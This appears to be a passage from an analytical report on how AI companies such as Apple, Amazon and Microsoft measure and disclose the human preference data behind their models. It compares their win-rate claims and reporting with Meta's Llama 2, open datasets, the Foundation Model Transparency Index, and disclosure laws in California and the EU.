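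So the same votes for AFM 3 Core can be reported as 46%, 61% or 66%. Apple mostly gives the first kind of figure, but for AFM 3 Core's answers about images it gives only the share of decided comparisons, "more than 61 percent". If graders had no preference as often as they did for AFM 3 Cloud's answers about images, the new phone model won about 29% of prompts and the old one 18%. Apple attributes these choices to "users", although it says in-house graders assessed the responses.

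Apple gives no prompt or grader counts for 2026 either, but these margins are unlikely to be due to chance. At 45.6% against 23.3%, about 50 independently judged prompts would be enough to rule out a tie between the models at the usual 95% level.

Apple also reports single-sided scores. Overall satisfaction with AFM 3 Cloud was roughly 36% higher than with the 2025 server model, in relative terms, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro added roughly another 10%. Apple doesn't publish the 2025 model's score. If satisfaction is the percentage of answers that graders found satisfactory, and the test was the same for all three models, that score was at most about two thirds, because a higher one would put AFM 3 Cloud Pro above 100%.

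### Amazon's comparisons with rivals

Amazon trained Nova Pro, Lite and Micro on human preferences, but in its first report it evaluated their general abilities with automated benchmarks. The win rates in that report are for images and videos. Annotators saw one result from Amazon's model and one from a rival model without knowing which was which. For images, Amazon used about 1,000 prompts.

| Amazon model and quality judged | Rival | Amazon preferred | No preference | Rival preferred |
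|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas, image quality | OpenAI's DALL·E 3 | 54.5% | 6.4% | 39.1% |
| Nova Canvas, image quality | Google's Imagen 3 | 48.2% | 5.3% | 46.5% |
| Nova Reel, video quality | Runway's Gen3 Alpha | 56.4% | 9.9% | 33.7% |
| Nova Reel, video quality | Luma 1.6 | 51.1% | 3.4% | 45.5% |

Amazon says Canvas has a higher win rate than the other models, but its lead over Imagen 3 is only 1.7 points. If each prompt counted once, chance could shift that gap by about 6 points in either direction. Reel's lead over Luma 1.6 in video quality is also within the range of chance, though Reel won clearly on consistency, by 74.7% to 20.2%.

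Amazon dropped image prompts when either model's filter blocked the result. This makes sense for comparing picture quality, but it means the comparison doesn't penalize a model that often refuses harmless requests.

Amazon again scored Nova 2 Lite and Pro on benchmarks, while people judged its image and voice models. For Nova 2 Omni, which makes images as well as text, Amazon had a vendor's annotators compare images for 1,000 prompts, and it reports win rates that count a tie as half a win. Omni scored 85.8% against Nova Canvas and about 60% against two versions of Flux-1 Kontext, but only 42.3% against OpenAI's GPT Image-1 and 39.2% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. AFM 3 Cloud scored 78% against its predecessor on text by the same measure, but Omni's results show that a model can beat its predecessor by a wider margin and still lose to some competitors.

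Annotators compared Amazon's voice model Nova 2 Sonic with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live on 200 conversations. They listened to two versions of the same conversation and chose the response they preferred. For languages other than English, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro wrote the users' lines, and people then recorded them.

Amazon claims better conversational quality than both rivals in English, French, Italian, German and Spanish. In Spanish, both voices scored at least 60% against both rivals, which supports this claim. In German, they scored 49.8% and 50.5% against GPT-Realtime, which is a draw. Amazon also published its losses in Hindi and Portuguese, where one voice scored 26.3% against GPT-Realtime.

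Amazon also used human preferences indirectly when it tested Canvas, by scoring images with ImageReward, a public reward model meant to predict which images people prefer. Canvas scored 1.250 and DALL·E 3 scored 1.052. These scores depend on the taste of the people who labelled ImageReward's training data.

### How people and programs tested Phi

In Microsoft's safety tests of Phi, people looked for harmful answers rather than choosing between two models, so the results can't be compared with Apple's win rates.

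Microsoft measured the effect of each round of Phi-4's DPO training separately, but only with benchmarks. Apple had people judge the effect of RLHF but reported only one result for the whole stage. Neither experiment shows how much the human labels alone changed people's opinion of the answers.

### Do these wins show that the preference data worked?

The 16 to 9 result is Apple's best evidence that training on human judgements improved its model. Apple says it compared RLHF with SFT, so architecture and pre-training presumably don't explain the difference. However, the RLHF stage also included mathematics and image problems that Apple rewarded by rule, which could account for part of the gain. Apple could test this by training another version using only the prompts with rule-based rewards and having graders compare it with the complete one. The reward model probably contributed a good deal,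 because Apple reported that the gains from RLHF were largest in human preferences.

The 2026 margins are larger, but they are much weaker evidence about preference data. Between the two generations, Apple changed the server model's architecture, scaled up pre-training, expanded post-training and used outputs from Gemini. Any of these changes could have produced much of the gain.

A comparison between generations can also completely hide the effect of preference data. In the Bradley-Terry model, winning 64% of decided comparisons corresponds to a gap of 0.58 between two models, and winning 88% to a gap of 2.0. Suppose preference data raised the scores of both the 2025 server model and AFM 3 Cloud by 0.58. Its effect would cancel out, and the whole gap of 2.0 would come from other changes, just as it would if preference data had added nothing to either model.

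Amazon reports human evaluations for models whose preference training it doesn't describe. It does describe preference training for its text models, but it reports no human evaluations of their answers. Its wins in human evaluations therefore don't show how judgements that train a model relate to judgements that measure it.

### Graders who share guidelines

If the people who evaluate a model follow the same written rules as the people who labeled its training data, a win partly measures how well the model has learned the rules. For example, the leaked Apple guidelines include a rule against adding outside facts to a text that the user has supplied. Suppose a user pastes in a fried rice recipe and asks for a summary. The SFT model adds a warning not to leave the leftovers on the counter, and the RLHF model, trained on labels that follow the rule, leaves it out. A grader following the guidelines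 would mark the warning as a fault, even though many cooks would find it useful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that graders following the guidelines and ordinary users would choose the same model on 70 of 100 prompts, and that both would choose the RLHF model on 40 of those. On the other 30, the graders choose the RLHF model 27 times, while users would choose it 10 times. The company would report that its new model won 67 of 100 comparisons, but users would have preferred it in only 50.

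Apple doesn't say whether its evaluators and its training graders are the same people or share guidelines, but there are signs of overlap. Instruction following and truthfulness were among the single-sided grades that Apple used in training in 2024, and both were criteria in the 2026 evaluation. Apple's 2025 account of human evaluation also uses the same football and soccer example as the leaked guidelines. The example may just be a convenient illustration, and it isn't publicly known whether graders used the leaked document for training labels, evaluation or both.

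The problem affects the 16 to 9 result most directly. That comparison isolates the stage in which the reward model trains the assistant towards its graders' criteria, so the result would include any advantage gained by following those criteria. The 2026 comparisons could have a different bias if the rules changed between generations, which is plausible given the frequent updates at Apple's Barcelona subcontractor. A 2025 model that had learned an older rule would lose points with graders who apply the current one, even if users didn't care about the difference.

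An evaluation that uses shared guidelines can still be useful. The guidelines help graders judge consistently, and if they describe what users want, the two tallies in the example would be close. Apple's gains from prompt selection also appeared on benchmarks that its graders didn't score, so its training must have done more than teach the assistant to please them.

Amazon hired outside annotators, which reduces the risk that staff will favour their employer's model, but it still wrote the guidelines for judging images and videos. It had less influence over the Sonic test, because annotators chose the response they preferred overall, without specific qualities to consider. Amazon published the question it asked them, which included an instruction to ignore pauses between speakers. It also published the 1,000 prompts for Omni, so other researchers could generate new images and have them judged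 by people who haven't read Amazon's guidelines. Apple has published neither its 2026 evaluation prompts nor its grading instructions.

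## What counts as detailed documentation: the company reports and open projects

Amazon says that it collected human preference data for Nova. Microsoft says that GPT-4o scored 798,000 pairs of answers for Phi-4, and on which qualities. Both companies have disclosed something about their training, but only Microsoft's statement would help another engineer repeat the work. To compare the reports fairly, it helps to separate four degrees of disclosure:

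1. The company names a practice. It says, for example, that people compared answers.
2. It describes the procedure. A grader saw two answers about leftover rice, picked one and recorded how much better it was.
3. It gives quantities, such as 40,000 comparisons by 300 graders, who picked the same answer 75% of the time.
4. It releases the data, so that anyone can download the rice question, both answers and the label.

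Each degree usually includes the ones before it, but not always. A company could put a million records online without saying who made the choices or what instructions they followed. A report can also describe one item precisely and omit another, so the table grades eight items separately.

| | Apple (2024–2026) | Amazon Nova (2024–2025) | Microsoft Phi-3 and Phi-4 (2024–2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | named ("a large volume") | named | quantities for Phi-4's pairs, but not for the human-labelled ones |
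| Annotators and their pay | annotators named, no pay | annotators named, no pay | no annotators of its own mentioned |
| Instructions | named, with the qualities to grade | named | described only for the judge model |
| Label scale | described | not mentioned | described for the judge model |
| Source of the answers | described | not mentioned | described |
| Agreement | quantities, without a sample size | not mentioned | not mentioned |
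| Use in training | described, with formulas | described in outline | described, with measured effects for Phi-4 |
| Data | not released | not released | not released, but the public datasets it started from are available |

Apple's reports are the most informative about human labels, mainly because they describe the label scale and the loss. They would get a higher grade for instructions if the leaked guidelines counted, but Apple didn't publish those and hasn't confirmed that its graders used them. In its 2024 report, Apple specifies that the people who rated candidate SFT examples were "in-house human labelers", but calls those who compared answers only "human annotators".

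Amazon's column would be more detailed if it covered evaluation, for which Amazon reports prompt counts, votes per comparison and quality checks. Microsoft's column is detailed wherever a machine supplied the label.

None of the three companies reports how many human comparisons it used for any model, though each reports other counts. Apple gives the size of a synthetic coding set, and Amazon gives the number of adversarial prompts a contractor wrote. So a general reluctance to publish numbers doesn't explain the omission.

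### A company report that gave counts

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the kind of figures missing from the table. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, because Meta took on more annotators and they got faster with practice. The annotators marked how strong their preference was, as Apple's did. Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines.

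The numbers allow checks that aren't possible for Apple. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch and tested whether its reward models gave the preferred answer the higher score. The next table shows the helpfulness reward model's results on the helpfulness comparisons. The last column gives the probabilities that Apple assigned to the same four degrees of preference in its loss function.

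| Degree of preference | Meta's reward model agreed with the annotator | Apple's target |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 95% |
| Better | 67.5% | 85% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 75% |
| Negligibly better (Meta adds "or unsure") | 54.7% | 65% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | |

If graders' choices were as predictable as Apple's targets imply, a perfect reward model would reach the percentages in the last column. Meta's reward model fell short of them by 10 to 18 points. The model may have been far from perfect, or annotators who say "slightly better" may agree with each other less often than a 75 to 25 split implies. The explanation could differ for Apple's graders, who had different instructions. Apple could settle the question for its own data by publishing the same four percentages.

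Meta also shows how the labels changed over time. As Llama 2 improved, the two answers being compared became harder to tell apart, and the share of "negligibly better" labels rose sharply. The last four batches contain 55% of all comparisons, so much of the data comes from when annotators were least sure. Reporting only the total would make the dataset look more informative than it is.

Meta reports that in its safety data, both answers were safe in 47% of comparisons, both unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one safe in 18%. It also lets readers question its filtering by disclosing that it left out every example in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer safer responses.

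Companies can report the same finding in different amounts of detail. Meta compared 180 human-written examples with its own model's answers and found the model often competitive, which suggested putting more effort into collecting comparisons and less into writing examples. Apple wrote in 2024 that its models' answers were as good as or better than human ones in some domains, but gave no sample size with the claim. Meta also reports that the margin in its reward model's loss raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%, while Apple gives no such figure for its own loss.

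Meta's report has gaps too. Its section on annotators omits their number and pay. Touvron and colleagues say annotators agreed more often when the two answers were clearly different, but give no agreement rate there. Meta released the models but not the comparisons, so Llama 2 reaches the third degree on several items and the fourth on none.

### Projects that release their data

Several developers have gone further and published the records themselves. For its 2024 dataset HelpSteer2, NVIDIA hired people to rate 21,362 answers, two to each prompt. At least three people scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer3, which the Rufus-Air researchers considered as a source of prompts, followed in 2025. Its annotators compare two answers on a seven-point scale that includes a tie, and NVIDIA publishes their individual judgements and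 written reasons. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI released MultiPref, in which four people, two of them with relevant expertise, judged each pair of answers.

The institute's open language models were trained mostly on labels that did not come from people. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the scores determined which answer was preferred. For OLMo 3, released in November 2025, the institute mostly paired an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and treated the stronger model's answer as better. Anyone can download the pairs for both models.

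| Project | Size | Who decided | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 1,418,091 comparisons | annotators whom Meta tested | no |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 166,353 comparisons, by Meta's count | crowdworkers | yes |
| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA) | 21,362 rated answers | at least three people per answer | yes |
| HelpSteer3 (NVIDIA) | 38,459 pairs in the training set | people | yes |
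| MultiPref (Allen Institute) | about 10,000 pairs | four people per pair | yes |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute) | more than 250,000 pairs | mostly GPT-4o | yes |

The released human datasets are small next to Meta's. MultiPref is smaller than Meta's second weekly batch of 17,072, and HelpSteer3 is about the size of the fourth. But MultiPref has four separate choices for each pair, so anyone can calculate how often people disagree, on which prompts, and whether experts disagree less than others. A larger dataset with one choice per pair wouldn't allow these calculations, and neither does Apple's statement that graders differed on 20 to 30% of samples.

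### What the Transparency Index asks about human data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, where Amazon received its zeros on human data, has the most systematic set of questions about disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 of which concern the resources that go into a model. The three on new human-generated data cover its five largest sources, the instructions for creating it, and the workers' pay, location and protections.

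A good answer about pay and working conditions can be short. In an invented example on the form that Stanford CRFM sent to companies, an American team earns $20 an hour, while a vendor's workers in Kenya earn 15,000 shillings a month and have protections against disturbing material.

The three questions omit half of the rows in the first table: the number of comparisons, the label scale, the source of the answers and the agreement between annotators. Another indicator requires the total size of the training data, but only to one significant figure. At Meta's average length per comparison, its 1.4 million comparisons come to roughly 1.1 billion tokens, while the model's pre-training used 2 trillion. The rounded total would be 2 trillion with or without the preference data. A company could therefore get every point on data without outsiders being able to tell whether it had collected ten thousand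 comparisons or a million.

Scores were poor across the industry in December 2025. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, and the median company got 6 of the 34 points for resources. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got at most 3 of these points, and Mistral and Midjourney got none. IBM was the exception, with a total of 95. That equals the sum of the highest scores in the index's three domains, so IBM must have earned all 34 points for resources, including the three for human data. IBM's score shows that a company can meet the standard, but a developer that uses no new human data can also earn the three points for human data, and in 2024 several companies said they used no human labour.

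Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has deteriorated, but the fall in the average score overstates the change. The team made many indicators stricter, added 55 new ones, kept only nine unchanged, and assessed a different group of companies. Some companies did become less open. Among the six companies that the index has assessed every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025.

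Apple and Microsoft have no scores in this edition because both declined to take part. Microsoft took part in 2024 with its older model Phi-2, but it had released that model without RLHF, so it could report little about preference data. The index team used public documents to assess six companies that hadn't submitted reports, but Apple and Microsoft weren't among them.

Wan and colleagues list several reasons companies gave for declining, without naming the companies. One said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third company said this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, yet the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

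A missing score doesn't prove secrecy either. NVIDIA also declined, although it publishes HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The index leaves out non-profit developers, so the Allen Institute has no score.

### What the law requires

Two laws now require companies to publish some information about their training data. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, and it counts fine-tuning as training. The summary must include the number of data points, which can be a general range, and the types of labels in any labelled datasets. In principle, these requirements cover preference data, and a sentence such as "between 100,000 and 10 million comparisons, labelled by preference" would probably satisfy both. The law doesn't require developers to disclose who the annotators were, what they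 earned, what their instructions were or how often they agreed.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template, from July 2025, sorts data by origin, such as public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, users and synthetic generation. It has no heading for commissioned human annotation, and developers report sizes only in broad ranges for each type of content. As with the index, a preference dataset would be counted in the total for text and not reported separately.

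Apple's June 2026 description of its training data is about as general as these laws allow and doesn't mention annotation. Amazon maintains a public summary for Nova 2 Lite, but its clearest statement that people annotate its data is in its answers to Stanford, which no law required. Microsoft's clearest statement is on the Phi-4-mini model card, which mentions human-labelled safety data. So the companies have said more about annotation in voluntary documents than these laws would make them say.

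### Why missing detail matters

The most practical argument for detailed documentation is that it helps others replicate results. Touvron and colleagues found that their reward models were still getting more accurate as Meta added data, even after more than a million comparisons. An engineer who copied Apple's loss and trained on 5,000 comparisons might get a much weaker reward model than Apple's and wrongly blame the loss. Meta also found that buying written examples for SFT from different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. If the same is true of comparisons, nobody can reproduce a company's results from its formulas alone, or tell whether a new algorithm or a better vendor produced an improvement.

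Meta itself made this complaint in 2023, when Touvron and colleagues wrote that the fine-tuning of commercial assistants is "often not transparent or easily reproducible" and that this limits alignment research.

Another argument for detailed documentation concerns the people who do the work. If each of Meta's comparisons took five minutes, including writing the prompt, the whole dataset would have taken about 118,000 hours, or 59 years of full-time work for one person. A reader can't tell this from a report that says only that the company "collected human preference data". Safety annotators also have to read disturbing text, and often write the prompts that produce it. Without details of pay or protections, customers and regulators have to rely on leaks and on accounts such as Luciana's. The BeaverTails paper needed only a sentence or two to give an estimated hourly wage and compare it with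 the local minimum wage.

The third argument is about whose preferences the model learns. Meta's report describes in unusual detail how annotators qualified for the work. Candidates took four tests. One had 31 questions in which they graded answers and ranked different answers to the same prompt, and they passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. Another had 42 questions, some on sensitive topics, and required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria.

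Tests like these remove careless people, but they also remove careful people with different tastes. Suppose the team thinks a retirement toast should be warm and short, but a candidate thinks it should tease the guest of honour for ten minutes. If she gives the "wrong" answer on five such questions, she fails, and the reward model is never trained on her preferences. The data then comes from people selected for agreeing with the company. Apple's and Amazon's graders may have taken similar tests, and if so, their preferences may be as unrepresentative of users' preferences as those of Meta's graders.

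### Reasons for withholding it

The commercial argument is that rivals could estimate a company's spending from a published count. For example, at an assumed $10 to $30 an hour, 118,000 hours of work would cost between $1.2 million and $3.5 million before the vendor's share. Lambert explains that researchers began using language models as judges partly to avoid the cost of preference data. The written instructions may be worth even more than the count, because they describe in detail what the company considers a good answer.

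This is a good reason to keep the data and the full instructions private, but a weaker reason to withhold a rounded count. Rivals would learn little from "about a million comparisons", since they already assume the company spends heavily, while researchers would learn whether a method needs thousands of comparisons or millions. Meta published exact weekly counts.

Privacy is also a good reason not to release some records. Prompts can contain personal details, and an annotator's written reasons can reveal who wrote them. But Apple says that it doesn't train on its users' private data or interactions, so their privacy can't be its reason for withholding its comparisons. The annotators' privacy could be, but a total or an agreement rate wouldn't identify anyone. Even pay and location can be published safely if the groups are large. Under the index, companies need to list only countries with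 at least a quarter of the workers, so a lone grader in a small country wouldn't stand out.

A third concern is that people could game the published documents. If a company published all its safety instructions, people could look for harmful requests just outside the listed categories. If it published its qualifying test, prospective annotators could memorise the answers. Partial disclosure avoids most of these problems. Meta listed the categories of prompt that its SFT annotators had to avoid, such as those that promote crime or dangerous behaviour, but didn't publish its qualifying questions. Anthropic published its red-teaming instructions for crowdworkers, but these asked for bad behaviour in general and didn't specify what the model would refuse.

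Companies can also game transparency scores. Those that prepare their own reports and discuss their scores with the index team do considerably better, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend heavily on effort. The team revised its initial scores in response to exchanges with the companies, and the average rose by 9.71 points. A company with staff to spare can therefore look more open than a busier one with the same practices. The companies' answers are still useful, and this is a reason to read them along with the scores.

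These concerns justify withholding the records and parts of the instructions, but not the number of comparisons, the label scale, the rate of agreement or a pay range.

### Do open projects document a different kind of data?

A defender of the companies could object that the comparison is unfair because open projects are easier to document. Open projects collect data once, to publish it, or have a machine label it, while a company collects data in rounds, from unreleased versions of its own model, under guidelines written for a particular product. The openness of those projects would then be weak evidence of what Apple or Amazon could reasonably publish.

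Touvron and colleagues compared Meta's preference data with seven public datasets. Meta's examples averaged 3.9 turns and 798.5 tokens, while Anthropic's helpfulness data averaged 3.0 turns and 251.5 tokens. The five datasets from other developers had a single turn. The largest of the seven, with 1,038,480 comparisons, came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where visitors' votes showed which answer was better. Nobody hired those voters or gave them grading instructions, so several of the questions in the first table don't apply to that dataset.

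Machine-labelled data is also easier to document, because an engineer can name the judge model and publish the prompt, and there is no wage to report. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the family of reward models that the Rufus-Air researchers later drew on, lists the models that labelled its pairs, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and several open models. It also describes their instructions. The judge models received the human annotators' guideline without the sentences about using language models and, for models that couldn't browse, without those about searching the web. Up to eight example comparisons followed. Publishing a judge's prompt can therefore also make most of a project's human guidelines public.

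This part of the objection helps explain why Microsoft describes Phi-4's machine-judged pairs more precisely than the few that may have human labels.

The objection doesn't hold for Llama 2. Meta collected comparisons of its own unreleased models in rounds, under its own guidelines and for use in an assistant, yet it published the count for every batch. Anthropic also collected comparisons between its own models' answers to train an assistant, and it released the comparisons themselves. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 fit the objection better because NVIDIA made them for release, but NVIDIA still had to recruit annotators, write instructions and handle disagreements, as Apple or Amazon would.

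Which questions apply therefore depends on the data. For example, the question about pay doesn't apply to GPT-4o, and the question about weekly counts doesn't apply to a dataset collected once. Apple and Amazon have both said that they used people's comparisons of answers to train their models, so every question in the first table applies to them.
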